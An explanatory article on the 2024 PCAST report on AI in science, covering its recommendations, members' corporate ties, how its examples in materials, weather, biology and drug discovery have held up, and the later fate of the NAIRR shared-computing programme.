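# "Supercharging Research": the 2024 report on AI in science by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology

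## What is the report, and what does it argue?

*Supercharging Research: Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Meet Global Challenges* is a report on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in science. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a committee of outside experts that advises the US president, delivered it to Joe Biden in April 2024. The council predicted that AI would "fundamentally transform the way we do science", described seven areas of research in which it saw the change beginning, and made five recommendations on how the government should support and guide it. PCAST argued that human scientists should direct research and AI tools should help carry it out. It called this AI-assisted science, and expected it often to outperform both unassisted and fully automated science in the near and medium term.

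### PCAST and its task

George W. Bush gave the council its current form in 2001, and each later president has rechartered it, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The council can advise but cannot spend money or bind an agency. Biden's council had 28 members, mostly from universities and companies. A White House order of January 2025 ended that council by revoking the order behind it, and set up a new PCAST. President Trump appointed the first new members on 25 March 2026 (White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026).

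The report came from a working group on generative AI, which is AI that learns patterns from data and uses them to produce new content, such as text, images, molecules or protein structures. The mathematician Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, and the physicist Laura Greene, chief scientist of the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, led the group. Before turning to science, they asked the public in May 2023 for ideas on how to detect and counter AI-generated disinformation and "deepfakes", in a call quoted in the online post *PCAST Working Group on Generative AI Invites Public Input*.

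The subject changed on 30 October 2023, when Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on AI. In it he told PCAST to report on the potential role of AI in research on major societal and global problems, and on the practices that would keep such use effective and responsible. Other reports and actions under the order were to deal with national security, labour markets, education, intellectual property, criminal justice and the authenticity of images and video. These took over the working group's original topic, along with some questions that a reader might expect PCAST's report to cover, such as how faster research would affect the job market for scientists.

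Ten of the council's 28 members prepared the text. The whole council discussed it in an hour-long online meeting on 23 April 2024 and voted unanimously to accept it, according to the minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024). PCAST published the report on 29 April.

### Why PCAST expected science to speed up

PCAST began by describing how science advances through experiments, theories, computer simulations and, more recently, searches for patterns in very large data sets. Each method has limits. Experiments and clinical trials are slow and expensive. There can be far too many candidate theories for people to examine, and a really new hypothesis may depend on luck or an exceptional mind. Simulations can be inaccurate or need enormous computing power. Data sets have gaps, errors and biases that older statistical methods can't handle.

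Most current AI works by machine learning. A training process adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large set of examples, so a programmer does not have to write out the rules for the task. Researchers then apply the model to new cases. Some of these models are foundation models, which a developer trains on broad data at great expense and others can then adapt cheaply to particular tasks. PCAST acknowledged that such systems have no deep conceptual grasp of their tasks and that their answers are not guaranteed to be correct. They can still be useful if they remove one of the bottlenecks and somebody checks the result. Tao told the council that they do so in three ways.

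*Picking out promising candidates.* A chemist may face hundreds of thousands of compounds and have the money to test a few dozen. A model trained on known compounds can rank the rest, so that the laboratory tests only the most promising. A wrong suggestion wastes one test. The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because a good compound that the model ranks low is never tested. In chip design, models can also generate the candidates. For each new manufacturing process, a chip maker must redesign a library of thousands of standard building blocks, which can take about 80 person-months. PCAST cited a tool that cuts this effort by a factor of more than a thousand.

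*Speeding up simulations.* A conventional simulation of the universe calculates the behaviour of each particle, star or galaxy step by step. Researchers can train a model on finished runs so that it learns the larger patterns and predicts the outcome almost directly. PCAST wrote that this takes less than a minute and gives an excellent approximation of what a supercomputer would produce in a month. Cosmologists can then scan millions of possible theories for those that would produce what their telescopes record. The approximations can be wrong, and PCAST wanted researchers to keep checking the fast models against traditional simulations, theory and experiment.

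The report argues that AI lets researchers use data that older methods could not handle. Social scientists care about attitudes such as people's pride in their work, which are slow and expensive to measure with surveys. People also reveal these attitudes in what they write, and a language model can sort large amounts of that text so that researchers can compare the results with ordinary measures such as income or education. PCAST added that AI "cannot magically correct for incorrect or biased data".

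The council expected some of the quickest gains to come from more routine work, such as writing code, reviewing literature and drafting reports. But it cautioned in a footnote that scientists who can write faster may write more papers instead of saving time.

The seven chapters of examples cover materials, computer chips, climate and weather, fundamental physics, social science, basic biology, and applied life science including medicine. Mathematics, Tao's own field, has no chapter and appears only in passing remarks and notes. The examples show that AI had already removed particular obstacles, but PCAST mixed these results freely with forecasts, some reaching into the 2040s. It gave no figure for how much faster science as a whole would go, which would have been hard to estimate because checking results remains slow. If a model proposes a thousand times more candidates and the laboratory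 still tests them at the old pace, progress depends on how well the candidates are ranked. Tao conceded this point for materials at the April meeting, where he called laboratory experiments the final arbiter.

### Three goals and five recommendations

PCAST set three goals for AI in science: to empower human scientists, to use the tools responsibly, and to share basic AI resources. It drew them as a circle in which each goal supports the others. Shared computing and models let scientists outside the richest institutions learn how the tools behave, and give everyone common standards for using them well. Responsible use makes it safer to share models and data, and leads to better-designed projects. A broad community of capable users then produces results that justify the spending on shared resources, and has a reason to support more of it.

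The links are plausible, but PCAST offered the circle as a vision of an ideal future and did not measure any of them. The circle also needs money to start turning, which explains why the recommendations begin where they do:

1. Expand shared AI resources, above all by fully funding the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme to give researchers shared computing, data, models and support.
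2. Give approved researchers wider and secure access to federal data sets.
3. Support AI research that brings together universities, companies, government laboratories and federal agencies.
4. Build responsible use of AI into research from the start, with written plans from the scientists who use it.
5. Encourage new ways of fitting AI assistance into scientific work.

In its slides for the April meeting, PCAST grouped the report's first two recommendations under sharing, the third and fifth under empowering scientists, and the fourth under responsible use.

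### The weaknesses PCAST conceded

The council acknowledged several faults in the technology. Generative models "hallucinate", meaning they produce confident statements with no basis in fact, because they generate what is likely to follow from the input, which can be false. Better training data does not fully fix this. Models also pick up biases from their data and the training process, and scientists often cannot tell how a model reached an answer. Training the most powerful models takes a lot of energy, and cooling the data centres can take a lot of water.

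PCAST's main concern about misuse was in biology, where the methods that design useful proteins could also help someone make a toxin or a more virulent pathogen. It also worried about synthetic data, which is artificial data made to share some statistical properties of real data. Synthetic data can protect privacy and fill gaps, but if researchers release it without a permanent label, others may mistake it for real observations and build on it.

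A small number of large technology companies build and own most of the strongest models. PCAST warned of an "AI monoculture", in which science depends on very few providers or designs and leaves whole lines of inquiry unexplored. Results are also hard to replicate without access to the model behind them. The council thought these problems could be partly eased by smaller models and by open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

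PCAST's main answer to the faults was that science already has ways of catching errors. Researchers can test an AI's output with an experiment, a clinical trial, a conventional simulation or formal verification, in which a computer checks that every step of a proof or program follows from stated rules. These checks are a good safeguard against hallucination if people do them, but PCAST warned that people may trust a convenient tool and skip them. The checks don't address energy use, misuse or corporate control, for which PCAST relied on shared resources, more efficient models and oversight.

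PCAST concluded that the benefits of AI in science can outweigh the risks under human supervision, and that the greater risk is that the United States will miss its chance to lead. It gave little argument for the second claim. It reasoned that other countries will develop the tools anyway, so the United States does best by leading on norms and good practice. But a country can lead on norms without adopting every tool as fast as it can.

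### The members' companies

Half of the working group came from companies, and four of those companies sell AI or the computing it runs on. Eric Horvitz was chief scientific officer of Microsoft, William Dally was chief scientist of the chip maker NVIDIA, Lisa Su was chief executive of its rival AMD, and Phil Venables was chief information security officer of Google Cloud.

Some of the report's examples are their employers' work. PCAST cited two Microsoft models: MatterGen, which proposes new inorganic materials, and Phi-2, a small language model that supports the case for cheaper AI. It also cited NVIDIA's ChipNeMo, an assistant for chip designers; FourCastNet, a weather model; and NVCell2, the tool behind the thousandfold saving in chip design. The notes list Microsoft as a publisher but identify the NVIDIA papers only by author, so readers have to look those papers up to see the connection.

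None of this shows that the examples are wrong, or that the companies shaped the text to serve their interests. PCAST listed every member's employer at the front of the report. The other half of the working group came from universities and research laboratories, and all 28 members had to approve the result. The report also warns about dependence on a few technology companies, which those companies seem unlikely to have added for their own benefit.

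The biggest request does overlap with these companies' interests, though, because a fully funded NAIRR would spend public money on computing, which they sell. At the April meeting, Dally pressed hardest for the money, saying that the country could lose its lead in AI through underinvestment. He may well have been right. But the company examples are best read as showcases. The group that chose them included people who knew the products well and whose employers stood to gain, so the examples need outside evidence before anyone relies on them.

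### Reception in 2024

The first responses were friendly and mostly descriptive. In *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research*, McKenzie (2024) summarised the recommendations for the American Institute of Physics and stressed that AI should support scientists, not replace them. In *PCAST Report on AI Features Social Sciences* (2024), FABBS, a federation of behavioural science societies, welcomed the report's attention to its members' fields. The Coalition for Networked Information (CNI) called the report important in *New Reports on AI and Scientific Discovery* (2024) and highlighted its theme of people and AI tools working together. On 6 May, officials, academics and 26 industry contributors gathered to mark the report's release and the first awards of the NAIRR pilot, according to the White House's *Readout OSTP NSF PCAST Event on Opportunities at the AI Research Frontier*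 (2024).

PCAST's own members made more searching comments before the vote. Andrea Goldsmith, dean of engineering at Princeton, said that researchers would have to write proposals to get shared computing time, which is hard work and could shut out the people the scheme was meant to help. The physicist Saul Perlmutter feared that the tools would leave people "armed but dangerous", able to produce what looks like real analysis but answers the wrong question. Tao had opened his list of examples with AI's prediction of millions of new materials. Less than an hour later Greene, who had just presented the report, said that nobody in her field of correlated electron materials believed that Google DeepMind's much-publicised materials predictions would help to identify new ones.

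## Have its examples from materials, weather and biology held up?

Greene had good reason to doubt DeepMind's materials predictions. AI has since improved hurricane forecasts much as PCAST hoped, and it has helped researchers find promising drugs. But in materials and cell biology, PCAST treated predictions as closer to discoveries than they have turned out to be.

### Materials

PCAST wrote that researchers at private companies had used AI to design millions of new materials, and that "nearly a half a million" of them were probably stable enough to try growing in a laboratory. Its source was *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* by Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), which presented GNoME, Google DeepMind's system for searching for new inorganic crystals.

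A crystal counts as stable here if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by splitting up into other compounds. In an invented example, elements A and B form a known compound, AB, with an energy of −0.60 electronvolts per atom, on a scale where the pure elements are at zero. The four atoms of a proposed compound, A₃B, could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, with an average energy of −0.30. A₃B would therefore count as stable if its energy were −0.35 per atom, but would tend to break down if it were −0.28. Chemists call the boundary formed by the lowest-energy combinations the convex hull, and stable compounds lie on it.

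Whether a material counts as stable depends on which competing materials are known. Suppose a chemist later finds A₂B, at −0.50. A₃B could now split into A₂B and pure A, which average −0.375, so at −0.35 it is no longer stable. This is why GNoME has two very different headline numbers. It found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with earlier databases, but only 381,000 of them were on the updated hull once they were also compared with each other. The older materials that stayed on the hull brought the total to 421,000.

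PCAST's "nearly a half a million" was a generous rounding, and it fits the total better than the number of new materials. In the slides for the April meeting, PCAST went much further and credited AI with finding millions of stable new materials that a laboratory could make automatically, which Merchant and colleagues had not shown.

The GNoME team had shown a much better way to search for new crystals. GNoME generated more than a billion candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network estimated their energies, and the team recalculated the promising ones with density functional theory, a standard approximation to the quantum physics of electrons, then trained the network on the results. Over six rounds, the share of the network's picks that the calculation confirmed rose from under 6% to over 80%. But the check was itself a calculation, so the 80% does not measure how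 many of the crystals can be made.

Some of the predicted materials can certainly be made. DeepMind took its starting data from databases as they stood in March 2021, and Merchant and colleagues found that other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. This is good evidence that the method can find real compounds. But 736 is about one for every 500 new materials on the list, and chemists did not pick those 736 at random.

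Cheetham and Seshadri, two experienced materials chemists, examined the rest of the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024). They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. More than 18,000 entries contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. One proposed fluoride had 30 fluorine atoms for every two metal atoms, with whole fluorine molecules inside the crystal.

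Their main objection was that many of the predicted crystals put two nearly identical metals, such as terbium and samarium, in separate, regular positions. At the temperatures where chemists make these compounds, the two metals would almost certainly mix at random, and the result would be a variant of a known compound. The calculations describe crystals at absolute zero and leave out the effect of such mixing. Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random and matched every one to a known structure. Ten is a small sample, but the full list had the same problem. Separating the metals this way makes a crystal less symmetrical, and the four most common symmetry types on GNoME's list, which covered about a third of it, are all uncommon among known compounds.

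DeepMind told 404 Media, for its article *Google says it discovered millions of new materials with AI*, that it stood by all the claims in the paper. It has a reasonable case on calculated stability, but critics complained that a crystal can pass that test without being new or useful.

Even the stability test depends on the method of calculation. Merchant and colleagues had repeated some of the calculations with a more accurate method, and about 85% of the materials remained stable. In *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, Aduru (2026) broke down 139,541 such recalculations by type of material. Overall, 13% came out as unstable, but the share was only 4% for one large group of four-element alloys and 31% for a group of four-element oxides containing metals such as iron, cobalt or manganese. Aduru measured disagreement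 between two methods, which does not show that either is right about a particular crystal. DeepMind also did not explain how it chose which materials to recalculate. Still, the breakdown gives a laboratory with limited time some idea of which materials to double-check before trying to make them.

The claim about automatic synthesis came from a different project. The A-Lab, at Berkeley, uses robots to mix and heat powders, and software to identify the products from their X-ray patterns. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that it had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined each product in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none was new. They thought that two thirds were probably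 known compounds in which the metals had mixed at random, the same problem that Cheetham and Seshadri found in GNoME. They also said that the software's analysis of many of the X-ray patterns was wrong.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, published more data in its defence. He conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality" analysis of the samples, VentureBeat reported in *AI meets materials science*, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said they had rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, with the other four inconclusive. They also removed "novel" from the paper's title and explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

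The A-Lab can therefore make many of its target compounds without a person at the bench, which is useful, but it did not discover dozens of materials in 17 days. Both critiques came out before PCAST voted on its report, Leeman's in early March 2024 and Cheetham and Seshadri's on 8 April, but the report's materials chapter mentions neither.

Scientists have since made some of GNoME's crystals. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) compared a later version of the list, with 554,054 entries, against the main database of known crystals and found 17 that chemists had recently synthesised. It also used machine learning to estimate that 347,833 of the entries could be made, but that estimate still needs to be tested in the laboratory.

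A crystal that can be made must also be useful. In its chapter, PCAST looked forward to superconductors that work at room temperature, but GNoME's measure of stability does not show whether a crystal will superconduct. This helps explain Greene's remark that nobody in her field expected DeepMind's discoveries to help. She was replying to the chemist Frances Arnold, a co-chair of PCAST, who had asked how anyone would verify AI's results in materials science. According to PCAST's minutes, Greene said that people must be involved at every step. She suggested interviewing researchers who had made successful guesses about new superconductors, then having AI search the literature with that knowledge. Tao answered that laboratory experiments decide whether a result is right. The A-Lab dispute supports them both, since chemists had to read the X-ray patterns by hand to establish what the robots had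 made.

### Weather and climate

A conventional weather forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the laws of physics to calculate how conditions change at each point, in small time steps. A learned model skips most of these calculations. Its developers train it on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state. The model then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

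PCAST described NVIDIA's FourCastNet, an AI model that could produce a week's global forecast in seconds with accuracy comparable to conventional models. It still needed a conventional system to turn scattered observations into a complete picture of the atmosphere at the start of the forecast. PCAST therefore expected AI models to work alongside conventional ones.

The forecasts have improved quickly. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks one from Google DeepMind among its best tools, as AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones, which gives people in a storm's path about an extra day of warning. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) compares the model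 with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. This is a strong result, but it covers only part of one season.

PCAST went further and predicted that being caught off guard by extreme weather would "become a thing of the past". This is much harder to defend, because the most dangerous events often have the fewest examples for a model to learn from. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They retrained FourCastNet on data without any hurricanes or typhoons of category 3 or above, then tested it on storms of category 5, the strongest class. The retrained model forecast ordinary weather as well as before, but it could not forecast the strongest storms accurately.

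When researchers removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model kept some of its skill there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. This gives some support to PCAST's claim that a model trained on tornadoes in Oklahoma can learn to model tornadoes in Ohio, though the training data must include violent storms from somewhere.

*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness. For record heat, cold and wind, the leading European conventional model beat several well-known AI models, which tended to predict less extreme conditions than occurred. Both studies tested older models than the one now forecasting hurricanes so well, and newer ones may do better.

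PCAST also imagined a government website where anyone could enter a ZIP code and see the likely climate and weather disasters of the next ten, twenty or fifty years. The method behind this is downscaling, in which an AI model trained on detailed local records adds the effects of hills, coasts and cities to a conventional climate model's coarse projections. Because this is thousands of times faster than a detailed simulation, researchers can produce hundreds of possible futures and estimate how likely a severe flood is.

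But if the coarse model puts too little rain over a region, the detailed map may repeat the error. Forecasters learn within days whether they were right, but nobody can yet check a projection for the 2070s. The local records also come from a cooler world than the one the model has to describe. The success of hurricane forecasts is therefore weak evidence for the ZIP code website's projections.

AI does not always beat simple methods here either. In *The Impact of Internal Variability on Benchmarking Deep Learning Climate Emulators* (2025), Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues studied models that imitate full climate simulations. On a popular test, a simple linear regression beat a large AI model on three of four measures, partly because of random variation in the test data. When the researchers averaged out more of that variation, an AI model could do better on rainfall.

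### Biology and medicine

Protein structure was PCAST's safest example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can be slow and expensive. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict these shapes from known structures and from comparisons between related proteins. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they are probably close together in the folded protein. Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

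Biologists still need experiments for the details of a protein's structure. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2024), Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found errors even in some parts predicted with very high confidence. In its slides, PCAST also credited AI with predicting the "structure and function of proteins". Function is harder to predict, because a protein's shape alone is not enough to work out everything it does in a cell.

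The larger hope was to simulate a whole human cell, so that researchers could first use a computer to test the effects of switching off a gene or giving a drug. PCAST admitted that this might seem far off but wrote that foundation models for biology were "poised to become commonplace tools" for such virtual experiments.

Researchers can already test a small part of that idea. They switch genes on or off in real cells, measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes, and use a model to predict the results of changes it was not trained on. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested five foundation models and two other AI models this way in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025). For pairs of genes, they compared the models with a simple method that adds together the effects of changing each gene alone. This method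 ignores any interaction between the two genes, which a simulated cell should capture. None of the seven models did better than the simple methods.

In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025), Miller and colleagues disputed how far that result goes. They argued that common metrics understate how well these models perform, and that some models beat an uninformative baseline when the metrics are better calibrated. They may be right, but a model can beat that baseline and still fall far short of a simulation that could replace an experiment. PCAST's whole-cell model was still a research goal when these tests were published.

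AI has done more for drug discovery, where it only has to pick good candidates for someone else to test. PCAST pointed to a "powerful new antibiotic compound" that Stokes and colleagues had described in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020). They trained a model on 2,335 molecules that they had tested against the bacterium *E. coli*, then used it to rank about 6,000 compounds from a library of existing and experimental drugs. Of the 99 top-ranked compounds they tested, 51 stopped the bacteria growing, compared with only two of the 63 lowest-ranked compounds they tested. Few studies check the rejected candidates, and this result suggests that the model was not rejecting many good ones.

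The best find was halicin, which cured infections in mice, including one by a strain that resisted every standard antibiotic. Chemists had already studied the molecule as a possible treatment for diabetes, but its use as an antibiotic was new. The team then searched more than 107 million other molecules and tested 23, and eight of those worked against bacteria. These results are impressive for so little laboratory work, but they are early, since many compounds that work in mice fail in people.

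Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone further. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target protein and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients that Xu and colleagues reported in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025), those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The groups were small and the trial mainly tested safety. On 9 September 2026 the company gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval, as it announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things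 go well.

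## What became of its call for shared computing, models and data?

AlphaFold, GNoME and one of the best hurricane models all came from Google DeepMind. PCAST did not want science to depend on a handful of companies. In its first three recommendations, it asked the government to share computing and models, open more federal data to researchers, and support joint projects. The government has since made the National AI Research Resource a longer-term program, but with a small fraction of the money its planners wanted. Scientists can download far better models than in 2024, mainly because companies chose to release them. The government has both invested in federal data and cut back on it.

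### The case against relying on a few companies

PCAST argued that when a company keeps its model private, other scientists struggle to check or build on research that used it. Suppose a sociologist uses a company's chatbot to sort a million job advertisements by tone. A second researcher can send the same advertisements to the same service, but the company may have changed or withdrawn the model. The second researcher also can't look inside the model to find out why it misread some of the advertisements. With a downloaded copy, the researcher could run the original model again and examine how it works.

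A separate worry is an "AI monoculture", in which scientists who all use the same two or three models might inherit the same blind spots and neglect the same ideas. PCAST reasoned that science does best when people approach a problem with different hypotheses and methods, though it did not measure how far any field had narrowed. Shared computing reduces this risk only if scientists use it to build or adapt a variety of models. A public programme that bought everyone a subscription to one chatbot would widen access without reducing it.

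PCAST added that people who study AI itself need large models as well as small ones, because a model's behaviour depends so much on its size. It also complained that companies draw researchers away from universities and government with higher pay. Shared computing wouldn't close that pay gap, but it might make university jobs more attractive.

### What NAIRR was supposed to provide

The plan for NAIRR is older than PCAST's report. Congress asked for one in a 2020 law, and the NAIRR Task Force, a group of 12 experts, delivered it in *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). Under the plan, researchers would apply through one website for time on computers run by universities, government laboratories and cloud companies. The same site would offer data sets, software, training and technical help. NAIRR would have an open zone for most research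 and a secure zone for sensitive data. Universities, non-profits, start-ups and small businesses in the United States could apply.

The planners wanted enough computing at the start to give 50,000 researchers and students 1,000 hours each on a machine with four graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. NAIRR could instead serve half as many people and let up to 40 teams a year tackle a problem on the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The planners intended to triple capacity later. GPT-3 was more than two years old when the plan came out, so NAIRR was better suited to giving many scientists a useful amount of computing than to matching the leading companies.

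The Task Force budgeted $450 million for the first year and $440 million for each of the next five, or $2.65 billion in total. PCAST rounded this up by about 13%, describing the cost as "on the order of $500 million per year over six years", or $3 billion. About 85% of the Task Force's budget would have paid for computing, data and other resources, with a new round of $750 million every two years because hardware becomes outdated quickly.

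### The pilot and what replaced it

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, launched a two-year NAIRR pilot in January 2024. Three months later PCAST noted that Congress had not yet provided dedicated money. It also said the pilot offered less computing power than leading companies or comparable programmes in other countries had. Britain, for example, had announced £300 million for the first phase of a similar resource.

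The pilot ran on what federal agencies and companies could contribute. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists 13 federal partners, and NSF lists more than 25 private ones. After Trump revoked the Biden order behind the pilot, an NSF spokesman told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that it was still running. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states with AI resources in its first two and a half years. Each team may have several members, and NSF says that thousands of people have benefited, but this is still far fewer than the 50,000 users in the first stage of the plan.

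In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre to turn the NAIRR pilot into a lasting programme. The San Diego Supercomputer Center at UC San Diego leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at UT Austin. The centre will run the website, connect suppliers of computing and data, train users, and take over suitable parts of the pilot. FedScoop reported that Trump's AI Action Plan had recommended a "lean and sustainable" operation for NAIRR.

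The award is lean, at $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. The Task Force had budgeted about $60 million a year for an organisation with much the same job. The award pays for running NAIRR, not for the large supply of computers that made up most of the Task Force's budget. NSF told FedScoop that the money comes out of its normal appropriations, so NAIRR has to compete with everything else the agency funds.

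A bill called the CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law. Members of Congress first introduced it in July 2023. Committees in both chambers approved it in 2024, as Axios (2024) reported, but it did not become law before that Congress ended. House members reintroduced it in March 2025, and four senators from both parties reintroduced it in the Senate on 29 April 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. The House Science Committee approved its version 29 to 0 in June, and LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) showed no further action by early September.

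The bill has broad support from both parties and from industry, so opposition does not seem to be the problem. Congress has not got round to passing it. The law would give NAIRR a firmer legal basis, but Congress would still have to approve the funding separately.

That money would be hard to find in the president's budget for 2027, which requests $3.96 billion for all of NSF, 54.7% less than in 2026, according to AERA's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request Proposes Deep Cuts to Education Research*. The Task Force's $440 million a year would equal 11% of that, though the plan would have spread the cost over several agencies. NSF would still prioritize AI, which its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists as one of only two "frontier initiatives", alongside quantum information science. Congress may also ignore the request. According to George Mason University's summary of the budget,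 Congress rejected the cuts proposed for 2026 and kept NSF's funding close to the previous year's level.

### The regional hubs and the Genesis Mission

In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. In each hub, universities, companies, charities and state or local governments will together provide researchers and students with computing, data and training. The programme shares PCAST's aim of reaching people outside the richest institutions, and PCAST had mentioned state projects as a useful addition to NAIRR. But the hubs depend on local partners, so a region with a wealthy state government or a large technology company may find it easier to put together a strong proposal. The NAIRR operations centre will coordinate with the hubs, which could help researchers in other regions.

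NSF says the hubs respond to *Science: A New Golden Age*, a July 2026 report by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. PCAST had made a similar case two years earlier.

In November 2025, Trump launched a larger effort, the Genesis Mission, by executive order. He told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models into one platform and use it on at least 20 challenges in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. PCAST had also hoped that shared infrastructure would lead to foundation models for science and to ambitious national projects.

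The Genesis Mission and NAIRR differ mainly in who chooses the questions. The government sets the Genesis Mission's priorities and its own laboratories are at the centre of the work, whereas a researcher at a small college can propose a NAIRR project no official has thought of. This difference bears on PCAST's monoculture argument, because a programme built around 20 official challenges could be very productive and still leave other lines of inquiry unexplored. The two efforts do overlap. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the NAIRR operations centre, told Bruch that the centre supports the Genesis Mission by giving the wider research community access to computing and data.

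### Who can use the best models now?

Open-weight models have done more than NAIRR to help scientists check and adapt other people's work. The best are now only months behind the best public models from American companies. A scientist can keep an exact copy of one, examine its parameters and retrain it for a special task. But developers often keep the training data private, so the scientist may not be able to tell whether it included the questions in a test. The largest models also need expensive hardware, which is a good reason to have shared computing as well.

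The best open-weight models are Chinese, which has become a political problem. The Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of them a security risk, The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and building American alternatives. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, so a ban could affect some government-funded scientists, depending on how Congress worded it. If it took effect before there were good American replacements, those scientists would have fewer models to choose from. Developing smaller, cheaper models, which PCAST had seen as a particularly promising use of NAIRR, would be one way to supply the replacements.

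The gap in access that PCAST complained about remains for the most powerful models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. PCAST attributed poor access mainly to cost and company secrecy, although it accepted that some models with harmful uses would need restrictions. Safety is now a much bigger part of the problem. More public money would not, and probably should not, persuade a company to share a model that its own staff think is too dangerous to release.

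### Opening federal data without exposing people

AlphaFold depended on public databases that biologists had spent decades filling. PCAST believed that federal agencies hold other collections with similar promise. Declassified satellite images could help researchers predict wildfires, records of past storm damage could improve estimates of future losses, and health records could show where hospitals put patients at risk. But many of the most useful records contain personal information.

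*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), which PCAST cited, is a good example of what researchers can learn from tax records. Elzayn and colleagues used confidential tax returns and audit records. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers for their race, so the researchers used names and neighbourhoods to estimate how likely each taxpayer was to be Black. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The range reflects the uncertainty in the estimates of race.

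Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for workers on low incomes. The researchers then simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit. They found that if the IRS concentrated on the returns with the most unpaid tax, it would not audit Black taxpayers at a higher rate. The gap tended to widen when the simulated audits aimed to find an error in as many returns as possible or concentrated on wrongly claimed credits. In May 2023 the head of the IRS told the Senate that the agency's own early findings also pointed to a disparity. The researchers could not have done this study with published totals, because they had to link each person's return, neighbourhood and audit.

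One way to allow such work is to keep the records in a secure place and have researchers analyse them there. The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, which the Census Bureau runs with universities and other partners, give approved researchers access to confidential records this way. Staff check the results before releasing them, because a table about a very small group could identify someone. The National Secure Data Service, still a demonstration project when PCAST wrote, is meant to make it easier to find and link records from different agencies. These arrangements allow detailed research, but approval takes time and the public can't see the underlying data.

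Another approach is to change what an agency publishes. Suppose 120 people in a county have a certain disease. If somebody knows whether every resident but one has it, and 119 of them do, an exact count reveals that the last person has it too. Differential privacy protects that person by adding random noise to the count. If the noise has a typical size of 2, the agency might publish 118 or 122. A reader can't tell whether the last person is in the count, and the figure is still useful because an error of 2 in 120 is less than 2%.

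The same noise distorts small counts much more. If only 4 people have the disease, the agency could easily publish 2 or 6, an error of half the true count. With the most common kind of noise, about one result in 15 would be zero or below. Researchers who study rare diseases or small minorities therefore lose the most accuracy, and good data on these groups is often the hardest to find.

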